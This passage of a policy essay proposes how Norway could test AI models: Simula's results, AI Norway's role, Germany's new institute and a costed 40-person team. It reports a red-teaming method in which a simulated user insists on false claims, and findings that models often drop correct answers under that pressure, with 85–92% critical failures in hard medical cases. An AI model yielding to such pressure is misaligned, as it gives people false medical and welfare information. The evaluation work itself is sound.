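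One model plays a persistent user who opens with a plausible request, then rephrases it, insists, and appeals to the honesty of the model being tested over several turns. Another model scores the conversation. Simula's *Safety evaluation of language models for Norwegian deployment* describes an early trial with five models and 36 scenarios. For the August 2026 report, the centre tested 21 models and scored each from 0 to 100 on six tests, running each test ten times per model. The scenarios involved Norwegian institutions such as the welfare agency NAV, the child welfare service and the login system BankID. In two sets of scenarios, the user confidently stated something false.

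Simula found that even the best open-weight model failed critically in about a fifth of its answers when the user persisted. In the hardest medical cases, where the user insisted on a false claim, 85–92% of responses were critical failures. Models often gave a correct first answer and then abandoned it, so a single-question test would have made them look safer than they were.

The tests also covered Borealis, a family of 15 models that the National Library of Norway built by further training Google's Gemma-3 in Norwegian. Borealis scored up to 22.8 points higher than Gemma-3 on Norwegian health scenarios. But the two largest Borealis models were 3.5 to 5.1 points worse at resisting a user who confidently insisted on something false. Riegler hypothesizes that the Norwegian training made them both more fluent and more accommodating.

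These results help to settle the argument between builders and testers. Simula found the weakness in Borealis without having built the model. But to check Riegler's theory, somebody would have to train several versions of the model with different instructions and compare them. Thaulow and Gulla are therefore right that explaining a failure can require a builder's skills, though a few people can do this work because it only involves adapting small open models. Borealis is also evidence against their claim that developers know and control a specialised model's training data, because Google did the original training of its base model, Gemma-3.

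The scores rank the models against one another but cannot show that any of them is safe enough for a hospital. Simula tested the models without the filters and source look-ups that a real service would normally add. It also used a model to do the scoring, and the international network's joint tests showed that automatic scoring can be less reliable in some languages.

Ten runs are enough to reveal common failures but not rare ones. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question in 1% of conversations, a tester who runs it ten times will miss the failure about 90% of the time (0.99^10 = 0.904). The tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is feasible for a few very serious scenarios, such as a patient describing an overdose.

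Other Norwegians have worked on parts of the same problem. *TryggLLM* (2026) introduced the first set of safety questions for Norwegian. The set consists of two English sets translated by hand and adapted to Norwegian conditions, and it includes both written forms of the language, Bokmål and Nynorsk. For *Rapport fra test av språkroboter 2025* (2025), Språkrådet, the national language council, examined texts from finished chatbots, because these are what the public uses.

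For frontier models, Simula's centre has mostly had to study what the developers publish. It compared the system cards (technical reports) for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google. It concluded that nobody should treat a system card as independent assurance. That is sound advice, but to get independent assurance Norway needs access to the models or a partner with access.

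### AI Norway and its two jobs

The government plans to give model testing to AI Norway, part of the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency. The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025) announced AI Norway as an advisory service and "driving force" for AI. AI Norway would also run a sandbox, a protected setting where companies can develop and train AI systems. The government made the communications authority, Nkom, responsible for coordinating supervision under the EU's AI Act and Norsk akkreditering responsible for accreditation.

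The government's budget proposal for 2027 would give AI Norway NOK 45.1 million, including NOK 30 million for AI safety. The money would pay for evaluating models and advising on their risks and which purposes they suit. *En trygg KI-modell er ikke et trygt samfunn* (Nichele, 2026) says AI Norway would also get a wider safety mandate and a role in international cooperation.

AI Norway would take some of its methods, tools and assessments from institutes abroad. In *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?*, Ruud (2026), who runs an AI company, thinks this could be a good division of labour but asks which part Norway has to do itself. Ruud points out that if twenty municipalities are considering similar products, one thorough investigation could save the other nineteen the work. The findings would have to reach them before they signed their contracts.

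He also asks whether the minister would count it as a success if ten municipalities decided against a product on AI Norway's advice. The question is awkward because AI Norway is meant to promote adoption. *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*, a government speech published on Regjeringen.no, describes its purpose as making AI easier for organisations to adopt and gives a target of 80% of public organisations using it. A unit with that target would have a reason to play down a weakness in a popular model.

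The plans may still change. In *Jeg er bekymret*, Braathen (2026) calls the new safety unit a good first step but wants a full institute, like those in the nine countries that cooperate with the EU on testing advanced models. According to Jørgenrud (2026), in *Tek Norge om statsbudsjettet*, the industry body Tek Norge wants more money for AI in general and considers the NOK 120 million in the budget too little for the government's ambitions.

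An expert group on AI and national security, led by OsloMet professor Olav Lysne, first met on 13 November and is due to report by 1 March 2027. Jørgenrud (2026) writes in *Biovåpen og løpsk KI under lupen* that the government will use the group's advice in a new AI strategy and a revised national security strategy. The group therefore has a good opportunity to settle who should test models before AI Norway has hired many people to do it.

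### Germany copies the British institute

In June 2026 Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided to create an AI security institute. According to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, the institute will analyse what advanced models can do, cooperate with similar bodies abroad and develop shared standards. Its main aim is to understand how the models affect Germany's cyber security.

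The industry group Bitkom wants Germany's institute to follow AISI as closely as possible. It has asked for salaries above the public pay scale, secure computers, flexible structures and political backing at the highest level. AISI's history supports the request for higher pay. The request for political backing needs care, because an institute backed by the head of government is also easier for that government to steer. Germany does not seem to have announced a host, a staff size or an opening date.

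Germany has about fifteen times Norway's population and may still not get access to frontier models. The Decoder found no official confirmation that the EU's efforts to test these models had led to cooperation with Anthropic or OpenAI. Bloomberg had reported that the EU's cyber security agency would receive Mythos, but the agency would not comment. Grimm argues in *Getting frontier access* that AI security institutes are European governments' best route to reliable access. They may well be the best route, since developers value AISI's tests, but AISI's experience in September casts doubt on whether the access would be reliable. Norway would be wise to design an institute that can still do its work when a foreign company refuses access.

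### Forty people for about NOK 105 million

The table gives a rough yearly cost for a hypothetical Norwegian team of 40. Everything in the middle column is an assumption, including the exchange rate of NOK 10 to the dollar.

| Item | Assumption | NOK million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 30 staff at an average of NOK 1.0 million; 10 senior testers at NOK 1.6 million | 46 |
| Other staff costs | 50% on top of pay for payroll tax, pensions, offices and administration | 23 |
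| Rented computing | 64 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, all year at $3 an hour each | 17 |
| Use of closed models | 1,000 long agent runs at $300 each, plus $200,000 of shorter tests | 5 |
| Specialists and security | Doctors, caseworkers and power engineers paid by the day; secure rooms and clearances | 14 |
| Total | | 105 |

The $300 for a long run is between the median costs of the two OpenAI models that beat AISI's hardest cyber range. The total is about NOK 2.6 million per employee. FFI had an income of about NOK 2.4 million per employee in 2025, some of it for Ukraine, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude. With the same mix of staff and the other costs unchanged, a team of 30 would cost about NOK 88 million and a team of 50 about NOK 122 million.

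Norway could therefore match the American institute's $10 million a year, though that is far less than AISI's budget. For comparison, Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) puts Norway's contribution to one shared supercomputer at around NOK 220 million. Time on that machine might replace some of the rented GPUs.

The NOK 30 million in the budget proposal would pay for about 11 people at these costs. They could do useful work on Norwegian public services but could hardly cover critical infrastructure as well. Pay is the most uncertain item. If the ten senior testers earned AISI's maximum salary of £145,000, or about NOK 2 million, the total would rise by NOK 6 million. That seems a good use of money, because the other spending in the table is wasted if a test is badly designed.

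The institute should run the tests that no foreign body will run for Norway and rely on partners for most of the others. The division of staff is also an assumption.

| Subject | Who tests | Staff | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian language and public services | The institute | 12 | Test complete services in Bokmål, Nynorsk and Sámi, with about 300 runs for the most serious scenarios |
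| Critical infrastructure | The institute, with the owners | 10 | Attack copies of power and water control systems; rehearse the loss of a foreign model |
| Open-weight models | The institute | 5 | Examine and retrain downloaded models |
| Hacking ability and safeguards of closed models | AISI and other partners | 3 | Check partners' reports and rerun a sample after release |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AISI, with FFI's advice | 2 | Read secret findings and brief Norwegian authorities |
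| Computing, security and management | The institute | 8 | Keep tests isolated, publish reports and work with foreign institutes |

Testing complete services matters because a municipality buys more than a model. Nichele, who is also a guest researcher at Simula, points out that an agent's memory can change its later behaviour even if nobody retrains the model. Testers should therefore use an agent for weeks, with realistic tools and permissions, before they advise a municipality to let it handle payments. Nichele also wants studies of how agents affect one another. The institute could start with two agents that already interact, such as a citizen's agent and the one that responds on NAV's behalf.

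Open-weight models deserve more effort than their market share alone would justify, because Norway can study them without anyone's permission. In AISI's newest hacking tests, the best open models trailed the closed ones by 4 to 7 months. A Norwegian team that examines a new open model in depth would therefore learn roughly what closed models could do half a year earlier. This is too late to warn of a new danger, but early enough to train people to read AISI's reports critically.

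Partners will want something in return, and Norway could offer its tests in Norwegian and Sámi, results from realistic power systems, and a few staff on loan to AISI. It would also need an agreement on what AISI may pass on, since AISI's reports contain secrets belonging to both developers and the British government. The AI Act gives the power to examine frontier models to the European Commission, so Norway should also ask the Commission to share what it finds.

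### FFI, a ministry or a civil institute?

FFI already has secure buildings, staff with clearances and the trust of allied laboratories. It would be the natural home for the proposed team if the main danger were weapons, but most of the team would work on subjects such as welfare offices and hospitals, where FFI has no special knowledge. FFI also classifies most of its reports, so municipalities might not be allowed to read its advice. Its double role as adviser and developer would also become a problem if it built AI systems for the armed forces and then judged the models inside them.

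A ministry could start fastest, since AI Norway already exists and the government has proposed money for it. Its advice would also reach public buyers easily. But the digitalisation ministry wants more people to use AI, and a small unit inside its agency would struggle to publish a report that embarrassed the minister.

A civil institute outside the ministry looks like the best choice for most of the work. Simula's centre has the methods, publishes its results and has already reported a fault in a model from another public body. It would need more money and better access to secret information. The centre also hopes to grow with private partners, but partnering with a company that sells the models it tests would be a mistake. The state could fund the centre directly for several years at a time and bar it from taking money from AI suppliers.

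About five of the 40 staff, including those who handle weapons findings, could then work in FFI's secure buildings, and AI Norway could pass the public advice on to municipalities. The government could also copy the rule that FFI's board, not the minister, hires its director for a six-year term. A director with that protection would find it easier to tell ten municipalities not to buy.
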